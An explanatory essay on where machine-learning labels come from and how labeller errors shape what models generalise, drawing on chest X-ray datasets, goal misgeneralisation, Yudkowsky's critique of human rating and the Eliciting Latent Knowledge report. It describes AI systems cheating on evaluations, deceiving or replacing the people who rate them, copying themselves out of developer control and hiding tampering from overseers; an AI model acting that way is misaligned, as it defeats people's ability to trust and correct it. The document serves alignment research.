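# Where training labels come from and how this affects what machine learning models generalise

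## Where training labels come from and what generalising means

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from examples. Each example pairs an input, written *x*, with the correct answer for that input, called a label and written *y*. A photograph might have the label "cat", and an email the label "spam". During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its output for each *x* comes closer to the matching *y*. The trained model can then take any input of the right form, including inputs that nobody has labelled. Researchers call good performance on new inputs generalisation. It is the goal of training, since the answers to the training examples are already known.

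A training label can come from a doctor, a thermometer, a set of hand-written rules, or another model. Researchers disagree about whether a label's source changes what a model learns. The disagreement is hard to state without first distinguishing the label, the process that produced it, and what its users wanted it to mean.

### One X-ray, one label and two rules

Chest X-rays are a good example because the reports used to turn images into labels survive. *CheXpert* (2019) introduced a dataset of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. Radiologists had written ordinary reports on these images between 2002 and 2017, rather than labelling them for a computer. A program later turned each report into labels, marking 14 observations, including pneumonia, as positive, negative or uncertain. The same program labelled MIMIC-CXR, a larger collection from a Boston hospital.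 *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes the program's three stages, which are extraction, where it finds phrases that mention an observation, classification, where it sorts each mention into asserted, denied or doubtful, and aggregation, where it combines the mentions into one label.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) describes a case where this went wrong. A doctor ordered an X-ray to look for pneumonia in a patient with a fever and a history of lymphoma. The radiologist concluded in the report, "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia," but the program marked the image positive for pneumonia.

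The *label* here is the entry "pneumonia: positive". The *labeller's rule* is the mapping from inputs to answers that the labeller actually follows, including any errors, here something like "positive if the report mentions pneumonia and the program fails to recognise the mention as a denial". The *intended rule* is the mapping that the people training the model want it to learn, here "positive if the X-ray shows signs of pneumonia". Where the two rules differ, the label matches the labeller's rule, and nothing in the pair of *x* and *y* marks it as a mistake. The program also used only the report, while a model trained on its labels receives only the image.

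Even the rule that the labels were meant to follow required a decision. Pneumonia is a clinical diagnosis, which doctors make from more than an image, but *CheXpert* kept it as a category for images that suggest an infection.

Rafferty and Rajan had two board-certified radiologists review 120 images from each of the two collections, 20 for each of six categories. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in each collection, and agreement on pneumonia ranged from 15% to 45%. These figures are not error rates for the full datasets, because the sample gave rare conditions the same share as common ones, and the radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. But in the CheXpert sample, at least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 images, and the original report supported the radiologist on 64 of those. Most of the labelling errors in that sample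 therefore seem to have arisen when the reports were converted into labels.

Labels taken from radiology reports don't always match what reviewers see on the images. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) compared reports with a fresh reading of the images for 1,000 studies. In 239 of them, the report counted as normal but the reviewers found something on the image. In another 194, the report counted as abnormal but the reviewers found nothing. Some of these disagreements arose because the two readings had different purposes. A radiologist writing for a colleague may mention a borderline enlarged heart, with caveats, while one labelling images for a dataset would leave it out. The labels for these X-rays therefore reflect the habits of both the radiologist who wrote the report and the program that turned it into labels.

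### Four sources of labels

Labels come from four broad sources. Human annotators look at an input and write down an answer, as when meteorologists name the clouds in pictures of the sky. Automated labelling uses a rule, an instrument or another model instead. The report-reading program does this, and a rain gauge could similarly supply the true rainfall for a radar image. Self-supervision takes the label from the data itself, for instance by hiding the next word of a sentence and training the model to predict it. Automatic checkers score an answer instead of supplying one, as when a computer runs code against a set of tests.

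When a model writes labels for the training of another model, researchers call them pseudo-labels, and they call the two models teacher and student.

"A human labelled it" can mean several things, including that a person only approved a label that a search engine had proposed. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that has been the standard test of image recognition for over a decade, was labelled this way. Its builders searched the web for pictures of each category and then asked people only whether that category was present, as *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) explains. A person who sees a desk with a computer mouse, a keyboard and a telephone on it will correctly answer yes to "mouse", even though other labels might also apply. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) instead asked annotators which of several candidate labels applied to each of 10,000 ImageNet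 images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the images needed more than one label. It also notes that when an image had several valid labels, the search query usually determined which one it got.

Large projects now deliberately mix sources of labels. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta labelled data for a model that outlines every object matching a phrase such as "yellow school bus". One model proposed phrases and another drew outlines. At first people accepted or rejected the outlines, which yielded 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. The team then used those verdicts to train "AI verifiers", which took over much of the checking and roughly doubled the pace of labelling, while people concentrated on fixing the hard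 failures. Many of the later labels don't fit neatly into either "human" or "machine", because one model drew the outline and a second model, trained to imitate human judgements, approved it.

A label can also be accurate without being the answer its users need. Google's *Datasets*, a guide for developers, distinguishes direct labels, which record exactly what the model should predict, from proxy labels, which record something close to it. Its example is a company that wants to send coupons for bicycle helmets to bicycle owners. The company has no record of who owns a bicycle, but it knows who recently bought one. A recent purchase is a fairly good proxy for ownership, though some people buy bicycles as gifts. Even if the purchase records contained no errors and a model learned to predict purchases perfectly, the company could still send some coupons to the wrong people. Labels mined from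 radiology reports are sometimes mistaken, but they are also proxies, because what a radiologist chose to write down is not quite the same as what the image shows.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Modern language models are trained on several kinds of label in turn. Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest stage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that starts from random numbers and trains on large bodies of text, predicting each piece from the pieces before it. This is self-supervision, and it produces a base model that is not yet much use for any particular job. The next stage, fine-tuning, is a shorter round of training on a chosen task, often with example requests as inputs and good responses as labels.

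Reinforcement learning gives the model no answer to copy. The model produces attempts, something scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the method can therefore only strengthen attempts that the model already makes at least some of the time. Researchers call the score a verifiable reward if it comes from an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with a known final answer.

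For tasks without such a check, the score usually derives from somebody's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several responses to the same request, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer. They then train the language model to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The human labels therefore affect the language model only through the reward model, which has to generalise from them itself. A language model can also make the comparisons, using written principles. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) traces this practice to work from 2022 that aimed to avoid the cost of human preference data.

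Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, went through nearly the whole sequence, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each step. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The team then fine-tuned the version that reasons step by step on about 2.3 million examples, many with answers written by other models. For a large set of Python problems, the team collected up to 16 answers each from QwQ-32B and filtered them for correctness by running test cases written by a third model, GPT-4.1. Next, the team trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and then used reinforcement learning that relied heavily on verifiable rewards. The Python examples belong under two of the four sources, because they are pseudo-labels filtered by an automatic checker, whose tests also came from a model.

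### Three senses of "generalise well"

Defining generalisation as good performance on new inputs doesn't specify how new the inputs are or who decides what counts as good. In 2019, a discussion under the post *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* on the web forum LessWrong considered whether learning human values from human labels is a special problem or ordinary machine learning. In that discussion, the post's author distinguished three things that "generalise well" could mean for a model trained on a large set of human answers to moral questions.

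Generalising could mean predicting more labels from the training distribution, that is, the same mix of inputs and answers that the training examples came from. Developers measure this by setting aside a random part of the data before training and scoring the model on it afterwards. The score measures how well the model matches the labeller's rule, including its mistakes. For example, if a program labelled X-rays for pneumonia by reading their reports, a model that repeats the program's error on a set-aside X-ray is marked correct.

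Generalising could also mean answering correctly in situations that the training set did not cover. In the thread's example, a model learns from handwritten numbers from 0 to 20, each labelled with its binary form, and is then tested on 21 and 33. In binary, 21 is 10101, which has five digits, like the numbers from 16 to 20, but 33 is 100001, which needs a sixth digit that no training label used. A model that had only memorised the training labels could read new handwriting of the numbers 0 to 20 without error and still fail on both new numbers. The post's author thought that a model would probably need a deliberately flexible design to reach 33, as well as extra information, perhaps from earlier training on something else. Progress on predicting labels from the training distribution might help with this but would not be enough.

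This difficulty is called distribution shift, which means that the inputs, or their relation to the labels, differ between training and later use. Inputs that differ in kind from the training inputs are out-of-distribution. The X-ray collections show that a shift can greatly reduce performance even when the labelling program stays the same. Rafferty and Rajan trained seven model designs on each collection and tested them on the others. They measured the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. One design, trained on Stanford images, scored 0.848 on other Stanford images and 0.561 on Boston ones. When trained on Boston images, it scored 0.879 on other Boston images and 0.501 on Stanford ones. Another design fell only from 0.742 to 0.696 between Stanford and Boston, though it also dropped sharply in the other direction. The images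 differ enough between hospitals that another model could identify almost perfectly which collection an X-ray came from. However, the labelling was not entirely the same across collections, because different radiologists wrote the reports that the program read.

In the remaining and most ambitious sense, generalising means giving better answers than the labeller gave. The thread compares this to a program that learns Atari games from human demonstrations and ends up playing better than any human. In the X-ray example, a model trained on the program's labels would generalise in this sense if it answered "negative" for the patient with lymphoma, even though this would lower its score against the recorded label. The post's author thinks this kind of generalisation often involves modelling the human expert as well as the task, so that the answers come closer to what people meant than to what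 they would have written down.

The binary numbers are an easy case, because their labeller never makes mistakes and "correct" has only one meaning. With a fallible labeller, someone has to specify which rule the model should apply to inputs unlike its training data. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) used a test set of 500 X-ray studies for which radiologists had labelled the images without seeing the reports, and another radiologist had labelled the reports without seeing the images. Suppose a hospital labelled a whole training set in both ways and trained one model on each version, using the same inputs and learning algorithm. Would extrapolating from the two datasets be one problem, which a better algorithm would solve for both, or two, because what counts as good extrapolation depends on who or what did the labelling?

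## The view that the source of labels does not change the problem

One answer to the hospital's question is that it faces the same problem whether its labels come from radiologists or from a program. On this view, it needs an algorithm that generalises well in either case, and a better algorithm would help in both. People who hold this view accept that some labels are worse than others, but they deny that human labelling adds a new kind of difficulty.

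### What the learner receives

A learning algorithm receives pairs of inputs and labels, with no record of where the labels came from. If a radiologist and a program gave the same labels to the same X-rays, the two datasets would be identical. An algorithm run on each dataset with the same settings and random numbers would produce the same model.

With enough data, it is also possible to calculate what the model should predict. Suppose that training minimises squared loss, the square of the difference between the label *y* and the model's output, written *f(x)*. For any given input, the expected loss splits into two parts:

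E[(y − f(x))² | x] = Var(y | x) + (E[y | x] − f(x))²

Here E[y | x] is the average label for that input, and Var(y | x) is the spread of the labels around the average. The model can't change the spread, so the loss is lowest when *f(x)* equals the average label. Suppose some X-rays look the same to the model, and 70% are labelled 1, for pneumonia, and 30% are labelled 0. A prediction of 0.7 then has an expected loss of 0.21, against 0.30 for a confident prediction of 1. The arithmetic is the same whether the split comes from radiologists who disagree or from a program that misreads some of the reports. Expected log loss, a common choice for classification, is likewise lowest when the model predicts the frequency of each label at that input.

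The formula applies only to inputs that appear in training. For any other input, *f(x)* does not affect the training loss, so the labels give no reason to prefer one value over another. For example, three yes-or-no features make eight possible inputs. If six of these are labelled "yes" or "no", four rules fit all six labels, because each of the other two inputs could be a "yes" or a "no". For each of those two inputs, two of the four rules give "yes" and two give "no".

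David Wolpert proved a general version of this in 1996, one of the results known as no-free-lunch theorems. Averaged over every possible rule, all learning algorithms do equally well on inputs outside the training set. An algorithm does better than chance in practice because the rules it favours tend to include the ones that hold in the world. The theorem assumes nothing about who or what did the labelling.

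The practical advice that follows from this view doesn't mention labellers either. *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021), an essay on building general-purpose systems, argues that large amounts of diverse data matter more to generalisation than clever biases in the model. Later experiments on CLIP, an image model that learns from captions, also found that its robustness came mainly from the variety of its training images.

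### The 2019 exchange

The LessWrong discussion under *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* contains both the view and the main objections to it. Charlie Steiner's post responds to a plan by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong for assembling a person's values out of many small preferences. Steiner thought that an AI trained purely to predict people would describe them at a more physical level than people use themselves, and that its concepts would then extend to new situations differently from ours. For example, wanting to be "healthy" and wanting to preserve a particular arrangement of organs lead to the same behaviour today, but once the technology exists, someone with the first wish might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone with the second would refuse.

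A commenter replied that this was a worry about generalisation, which everyone in machine learning already knows is important, and asked whether Steiner thought better machine learning would solve it. The commenter also pointed out that people's brains encode the world differently, yet a visitor to a foreign country can learn the locals' values reasonably well. Steiner answered that people who agree on all the everyday cases can still disagree widely about trolley problems or visions of utopia. He suspected that the visitor succeeds by learning which concepts the locals use, and would do much worse after seeing only a snippet of their behaviour without being able to talk to them. He thought many proposals for teaching values to an AI left the AI in that position.

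Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning, had argued that its networks generalise poorly beyond their training examples. The commenter reasoned that if Marcus was right, researchers would have to fix this before they could build an AI with general human-level abilities, and anyone trying to make such an AI safe could use the improved algorithms. Mainstream machine learning routinely relies on human labels, and the commenter did not think that this "fundamentally changes the nature of the generalization problem". The commenter therefore saw little sense in designing elaborate safety schemes around the weaknesses of current algorithms.

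Steiner replied that training data do not determine how to generalise beyond them, so all the information that does must come from the model and the training procedure. His example was dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout helps with image recognition because it favours smooth boundaries between categories, and people chose it knowing that the real boundaries are usually smooth. Steiner thought humans would have to do "hard, complicated work" to single out human values from everything else one could learn about people.

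The no-free-lunch argument therefore partly supports both sides. It applies to every labeller, which fits the commenter's position. But it also means that a general improvement in algorithms may not be enough, because assumptions that suit photographs of animals need not suit moral questions. The commenter answered that the missing knowledge could come from transfer learning, in which a model uses what it learned on another task. Children generalise from far fewer examples than algorithms do, so the commenter expected that algorithms could improve greatly. The commenter also cited the deep learning researcher Ian Goodfellow, who regards object recognition as learning human preferences about how to categorise images. Nobody in the field seemed to need separate algorithms for learning about human values, which the commenter took as a sign that the problem was the same.

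Steiner thought one could equally describe object recognition as learning human *behaviour* at categorising images. He would count it as a failure if an AI did exactly what a person would do, or chose exactly the action that a person would mark as correct when putting together a training set. He also gave inverse reinforcement learning and imitation learning as examples of special methods. The first uses an explicit model of a person to work out their goals from their actions, and the second often models the human too. The commenter had by then limited the claim to supervised learning, so these examples don't directly refute it, but they show that researchers sometimes find it useful to model the labeller as well as the task.

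The commenter saw Steiner's distrust of human answers as a new objection, but argued that it too was a case of distribution shift, because people form their moral intuitions on everyday questions and those intuitions become unreliable on strange ones. The commenter also asked whether Steiner would trust a faithful digital copy of a benevolent person, and argued that if even that would turn out badly, people could hardly trust themselves to build AI. Steiner thought the copy would probably just keep working on the alignment problem, which would be useful but would leave the problem for the copy to solve. He agreed that people suffer from distribution shift, and concluded that an AI should model the humans it learns from, including their tendency to say foolish things about remote situations to protect their self-image.

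Calling both problems distribution shift hides a difference between them. A model can fail on new inputs because it generalised badly from good labels, and a better algorithm may correct that. But if the labeller gives bad answers on the new inputs, an algorithm that predicts those answers more accurately will reproduce them.

### Active learning as a reply

The commenter's most concrete proposal was active learning, in which the algorithm chooses which inputs people should label. It would find every reasonable rule for extending the existing labels, then invent examples on which these rules disagree. People would label those examples until the remaining rules agreed closely enough. This could resolve the sort of ambiguity in Armstrong's example, where an AI that learns from videos of happy people might conclude that it should make people happy, or that it should make more such videos. Asking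 about people who are happy with no camera nearby would distinguish the two goals.

A learner that chooses which examples to have labelled can need far fewer labels. Suppose the intended rule is a cut-off on a scale with 1,000 steps, with "no" below it and "yes" above. The learner can ask for the label of the middle step, discard the half of the scale that the answer rules out, and repeat. It finds the cut-off in about ten questions, whereas a learner given randomly chosen examples would typically need more than a thousand to locate it exactly.

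A system can also ask for help only when it needs it. Taylor et al. (2016) describe the research problem of building systems that flag cases where the training data don't determine the answer, called inductive ambiguity identification. The commenter in the 2019 thread thought this made perfect generalisation unnecessary, since it would be enough for a system to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask.

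In practice, a learner can't list every reasonable rule. In a later discussion, collected in *All of John_Maxwell's Comments + Replies*, John Maxwell suggested training a diverse range of models that all fit the data. Where the models disagree, the labels don't determine the answer. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano broadly agreed with the related idea of training many models and stopping if any of them reports a problem. He added that this fails if training has pushed some models to produce alarming outputs or to disagree for the sake of it. A procedure that rewards variety therefore has to avoid producing such disagreements.

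The bigger weakness of active learning is that it depends on correct answers. In the cut-off example, one wrong answer to the first question eliminates the half of the scale that contains the true cut-off. Asking several people will usually catch a slip, but not a mistake they all share. Steiner described a worse version, in which the cases the system is most uncertain about are also very hard for people, who answer confidently anyway, and the system treats their answers as strong evidence. Active learning is therefore a good way to resolve ambiguity in the labels if the labeller is reliable on the new questions.

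### Failures under correct labels

The best evidence for the view comes from models that learned the wrong thing from correct labels. Eliezer Yudkowsky retells the classic example in *Magical Categories*, an essay against the idea that a capable learner will automatically draw the distinctions people find obvious. Researchers supposedly trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs, but it learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. Nobody has traced the story to a source, and it may well be a legend, but researchers have since produced the same kind of failure under controlled conditions.

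D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet. The copies had the same design, data and labels, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images and about 2.4 points on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues use the term underspecification for cases where a training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on familiar data but behave differently elsewhere. ImageNet has many wrong labels, but they can't explain these differences, because every copy learned from the same labels.

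Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right. When tested on levels with the coin in random places, the agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters competently, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct in every training level, but it fitted "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" equally well, and the agents had learned something closer to the second rule. Placing the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels made them much less likely to miss it.

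Shah and colleagues (2022) report comparable behaviour in a language model in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals*. They prompted DeepMind's Gopher with ten worked examples, each containing questions about the values of two unknown variables, followed by the value of an expression. When they then gave it sums with no unknowns, its output still included at least one needless question, such as what the value of 6 was. All ten examples were correct, and they were consistent both with asking only for values that are needed and with always asking something before answering.

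These are old and mostly small systems, but more recent models show related failures. Vafa and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) trained a model on simulated planetary orbits that obeyed Newton's laws. The labels were the planets' next positions, so no human wrote them, and the model learned to predict them accurately. They then fine-tuned the model to predict the forces acting on the planets. The formulas that best described its predictions did not resemble Newton's law of gravitation and differed between samples of solar systems. Leading language models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, also failed to follow Newton's law when asked to predict forces from a few examples.

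*Value generalisation 2*, a 2026 post, describes a small test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The test was based on the story that Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes responded by holding up a plucked chicken. In the test's version, which did not mention a chicken, Diogenes held someone small and pale by the neck and claimed that anyone so stupid could not be human. The model noticed the resemblance to the story and recommended using a chicken to make the point, but it insisted that the captive was clearly human. This is a single anecdote, and many human readers might have been misled too. Still, it's hard to blame a mistaken label for the error, since the model evidently knew about the chicken and did not connect it with the description.

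A commenter under the same post gives a more serious example. The evaluator METR could not properly evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because of widespread cheating, and the commenter suspects that such models aim to succeed at the task in the narrowest plausible sense. This example supports the view less strongly than the orbits or the coin do, because if automatic checks rewarded cheating during training, some of the scores were wrong, and the model may have generalised from them quite accurately.

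### From forks to ethical judgements

If all these failures have the same cause, the same remedy should apply to labels of every kind. *Broadening the training set for alignment* makes this case for ethical judgements, using a loose analogy with a network that its author's laboratory trained to recognise forks. Suppose the training set has forks with three, four and five tines. A four-tined fork of a slightly new design is close to the training data. A fork with two or six tines differs from the training examples in only one way, and the network may well get it wrong. A two-tined wooden fork, lit from behind and seen from below through a glass table, is much further from the training data.

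The post compares the last of these forks to training a chatbot and hoping that its good behaviour extends to running the world. It recommends adding training cases about such high-stakes decisions, for instance one in which a user argues persuasively that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control. Developers would also vary the irrelevant details of each case, as they might vary the lighting on a fork.

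The post admits that this might not be enough, and that little research has tested it directly. It also raises the problem that someone has to decide how the system *should* classify the new cases, and people may not have a settled answer. Little depends on how they label a two-tined fork, but with a novel moral question, choosing the label may be the hardest part.

### Where the argument falls short

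The evidence shows that extrapolation is a problem for every source of labels, but not that it is the only problem. The thought experiment with identical files assumes that the radiologist and the program write the same labels, and in practice they don't. When the labels differ, the formula for squared loss implies that the source does matter, because the average label is whatever the labeller tends to write, including systematic errors.

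In CoinRun, the rule the agents learned matched the intended rule throughout training and differed from it only when the coin was moved. The X-ray label for the patient with lymphoma, by contrast, was already wrong in the dataset. Adding levels with the coin in new places worked because the game gives the correct reward wherever the coin is, but adding X-rays labelled by the same program would add more of its errors.

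It also matters whether anyone can discover the failure. *Value generalisation 2* argues that an AI can test its factual beliefs against the world, but that values have no such ground truth. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin and count how often the agents missed it, but nobody can count mistakes this way on a moral question that people have never settled. The useful distinction is whether someone can check the answer independently of the labeller, and this does not neatly separate human labels from the rest. Doctors can compare a radiologist's label with later tests, while a company's purchase records can be accurate and still not show who owns a bicycle.

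Some defenders of the view would reply that experiments could test all this. In 2016, someone who wanted to treat alignment as a set of learning problems argued to Yudkowsky that the difficulty of each problem was an empirical question. Yudkowsky (2016) worried that the question might not be answered in time. Simple systems might show flaws that one side expected greater predictive power to fix, and nobody could settle the disagreement until the powerful systems existed.

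Maxwell's later discussions also suggest that the remaining difficulty is not unique to people. Maxwell had proposed training a system to predict what hypothetical sensors would show. Christiano replied that the system could end up predicting whatever process had generated its training data about those sensors. This supports the claim that human labels are not special, but only because instruments share the difficulty that the view was meant to dismiss.

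John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, made the same point to Maxwell using the example of a koala classifier. Wentworth argued that "koala" is a different concept from the physical process that generates the label "koala", and that a system could predict better by modelling the process. Maxwell answered that if a model of koalas and a model of the labelling process both classify every koala correctly, they have the same loss, so the labels give no reason to prefer the model of the process. Maxwell is right if the labels contain no mistakes, but if the labeller predictably mistakes some other animal for a koala, the model of the labelling process has the lower loss.

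## The view that a model learns whatever produced its labels

The opposing view is that the source of labels matters because it determines which rule fits them best. If the labeller's mistakes follow a pattern, the best-fitting rule will be the labeller's, as Wentworth's koala classifier illustrates.

### Patterned and random mistakes

Suppose a person sorts 1,000 training images into two categories and puts 50 of them in the wrong one. Those 50 are the only images with a small stamp in the corner. The intended rule agrees with 95% of the labels, while the labeller's rule, which reverses the correct answer whenever the stamp is present, agrees with all of them. A model that can detect the stamp will therefore reach a lower loss by learning the labeller's rule.

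On held-out images labelled by the same person, a model that copies the labeller's mistakes will score 100%, and a model that learned the intended rule will score 95%. Measured against the correct answers, the scores are reversed. If half of the images the models are later used on have the stamp, the gap grows from five points to 50, because the model that copies the mistakes gets every stamped image wrong while the other still gets every image right.

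Now suppose the 50 mistakes fell at random. The intended rule again agrees with about 95% of the labels, but this time no learnable rule does better on new images, because nothing in an image predicts whether its label is wrong. A large network could memorise the 50 wrong labels, but that wouldn't help it predict the next one. The error rate is the same in both cases, so it can't determine which rule a model learns.

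When label errors follow a pattern, collecting more labels makes a model more likely to learn them. This can be shown by counting the bits that someone who already has the images needs to record every label exactly. If they start from the intended rule, they must also record which labels depart from it. At an error rate of 5%, this takes about 0.29 bits per label, or 286 bits for 1,000 labels and 2,860 for 10,000. If they start from the labeller's rule instead, they have to describe the stamp only once, however many labels there are. An algorithm that prefers simple rules may therefore learn the intended rule when labels are few or the pattern is complicated, but with enough labels the labeller's rule gives the shorter description.

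### Yudkowsky on human raters

The stamp is invented, but Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that people who rate an AI's outputs do make mistakes of this kind. His argument appears in *agi ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, published by his research institute, MIRI. He calls the raters' mistakes "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If so, the best predictor of human ratings is a psychological model of the raters, which also predicts when they will give a bad output a high score. Yudkowsky considers this a fact about the environment rather than about any one algorithm. A better algorithm would then find the raters' errors sooner, which is closer to Steiner's worry in the 2019 thread than to the commenter's hope.

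Yudkowsky then turns from predicting ratings to maximising them. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 plans, of which 20 are good. A rater judges plans correctly except for those with a certain misleading feature, which the rater gets backwards. If 50 plans have the feature, including one of the good ones, the rater is right about 95% of the plans. But the rater approves 19 good plans without the feature and 49 bad plans with it, so 72% of the 68 approved plans are bad. A model that has learned the rater's rule perfectly will approve the same 68. If the rater had made random mistakes at the same rate, a model with enough examples could have learned to approve only the 20 good plans.

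An AI that designs its own plans could make this much worse by putting the misleading feature into all of them. In the stamp example, the later images happened to be different, but here the search for high ratings causes the distribution shift, moving the plans towards cases where the rater is wrong.

Two other points in MIRI's list explain why Yudkowsky doesn't expect further training to fix this. The first is that the world corrects a system's beliefs but not its values, a contrast *Value generalisation 2* later drew too. The second is that nobody knows how to use a reward to direct a system towards things in the world rather than towards the sensor readings and rewards that stand for them. One way to get a high reward is to deceive or replace the people who give it.

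The claim about prediction follows from the arithmetic if raters' errors are regular. The list asserts that they are but gives no measurements, and some human errors are surely just slips. The lethal conclusion also requires a very capable system that maximises the ratings, which goes far beyond fitting a classifier to labels. The claim about prediction applies to automated labels too. The program that labelled the chest X-rays follows fixed rules, so its errors are entirely predictable from the reports, but a model that sees only the images can learn only the part of the pattern that shows up in them.

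### The human simulator and the direct translator

A related problem arises even if people never make a mistake. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI operates a large array of equipment to protect a diamond. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to footage they like.

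Some of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must somehow have taken the tampering into account. The information that people need is therefore inside the predictor, and the problem is how to extract it.

The obvious approach is to train an extra component, the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People write the training answers, but only for situations simple enough for them to be sure. Developers hope the reporter will keep answering correctly in situations people can't judge.

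Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and determines whether it counts as "inside the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would believe. In training, people always understand what happened, so the two give identical answers. If the AI later replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the translator will answer that the diamond is gone, and the simulator will answer that it is still there.

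When every label is correct, the translator and the simulator have the same loss. When a human labeller makes a mistake, the simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces the mistake while the translator is penalised for giving the right answer. Christiano and colleagues call the simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", since the labels did come from a person looking at footage. The simulator is the most general form of the labeller's rule, and tampering that nobody can detect has the same role here as the stamp.

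Researchers could break a similar tie in CoinRun by moving the coin. Adding examples doesn't help in the same way here, because the human simulator will also fit any new labels the same person writes.

A better-informed labeller helps only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person could operate the vault, try to fool people watching, and then label the footage. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, and an observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong. A reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 flaws gets it right, but it will still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

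Giving the labellers AI assistants to improve their understanding leads to the same result, because the reporter can simulate people with assistants. The assistants might also be unable to help the labellers understand everything the model has learned. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a gap between what training can build into a model and what people could learn through science with similar computing resources.

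### Why simple penalties don't separate them

If the labels can't distinguish the two reporters, developers might penalise something else about the simulator, such as its size. Christiano and colleagues consider several such penalties, and for each one they look for a conceivable situation in which training would still produce the simulator.

A penalty on complexity may favour the translator when the predictor is small, but it favours the simulator when the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, which stays the same size however large the predictor is. The translator needs only a sort of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, but this dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents a room as atoms, for example, the translator has to get from atoms to molecules to solid objects before it can count the people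 in the room.

A penalty on computing time has the same problem, though the case against it is less decisive. The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made, and this saving may grow as the predictor does. But the penalty would favour the translator only if the training questions made simulating a person slow enough. Christiano and colleagues could neither construct a dataset that guarantees this nor rule one out.

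Developers could also penalise a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. The simulator needs the finished footage, but the translator could answer as soon as the predictor has established where the diamond is. The counterexample is a careful robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and then steals it only if nobody will find out. After the rigging, the predictor can establish that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can establish whether that belief is true, so the penalty favours a reporter that answers with what people will believe.

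Developers could also check whether answers are consistent across situations. A simulator might report tampering in one case and deny it in a nearly identical case where the evidence is off camera. However, a reporter could pass these checks by predicting which combinations of answers people would find consistent.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* sorts them by the counterexamples they face. One winning idea was to penalise abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a robber puts up a screen showing an undisturbed room, taking a second the first time, half a second the next, and so on until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator's answers hardly change from one attempt to the next, while the simulator switches suddenly from reporting a theft to reporting that all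 is well. The penalty works if the predictor represents similar situations in similar ways, but it may not. A predictor that stored its knowledge as sentences could represent two opposite situations with sentences that differ only by the word "not".

### Replies to the problem

These counterexamples only have to be possible, because ARC rejects a method if it fails in even one conceivable case. ARC sets this standard because it wants methods that will still work on systems much more capable than today's. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that ordinary training would produce the direct translator, since the predictor already has the information and translating it may be the most natural way to answer. Their argument shows that correct labels don't guarantee an honest reporter, but it doesn't estimate how often a real network would become a human simulator.

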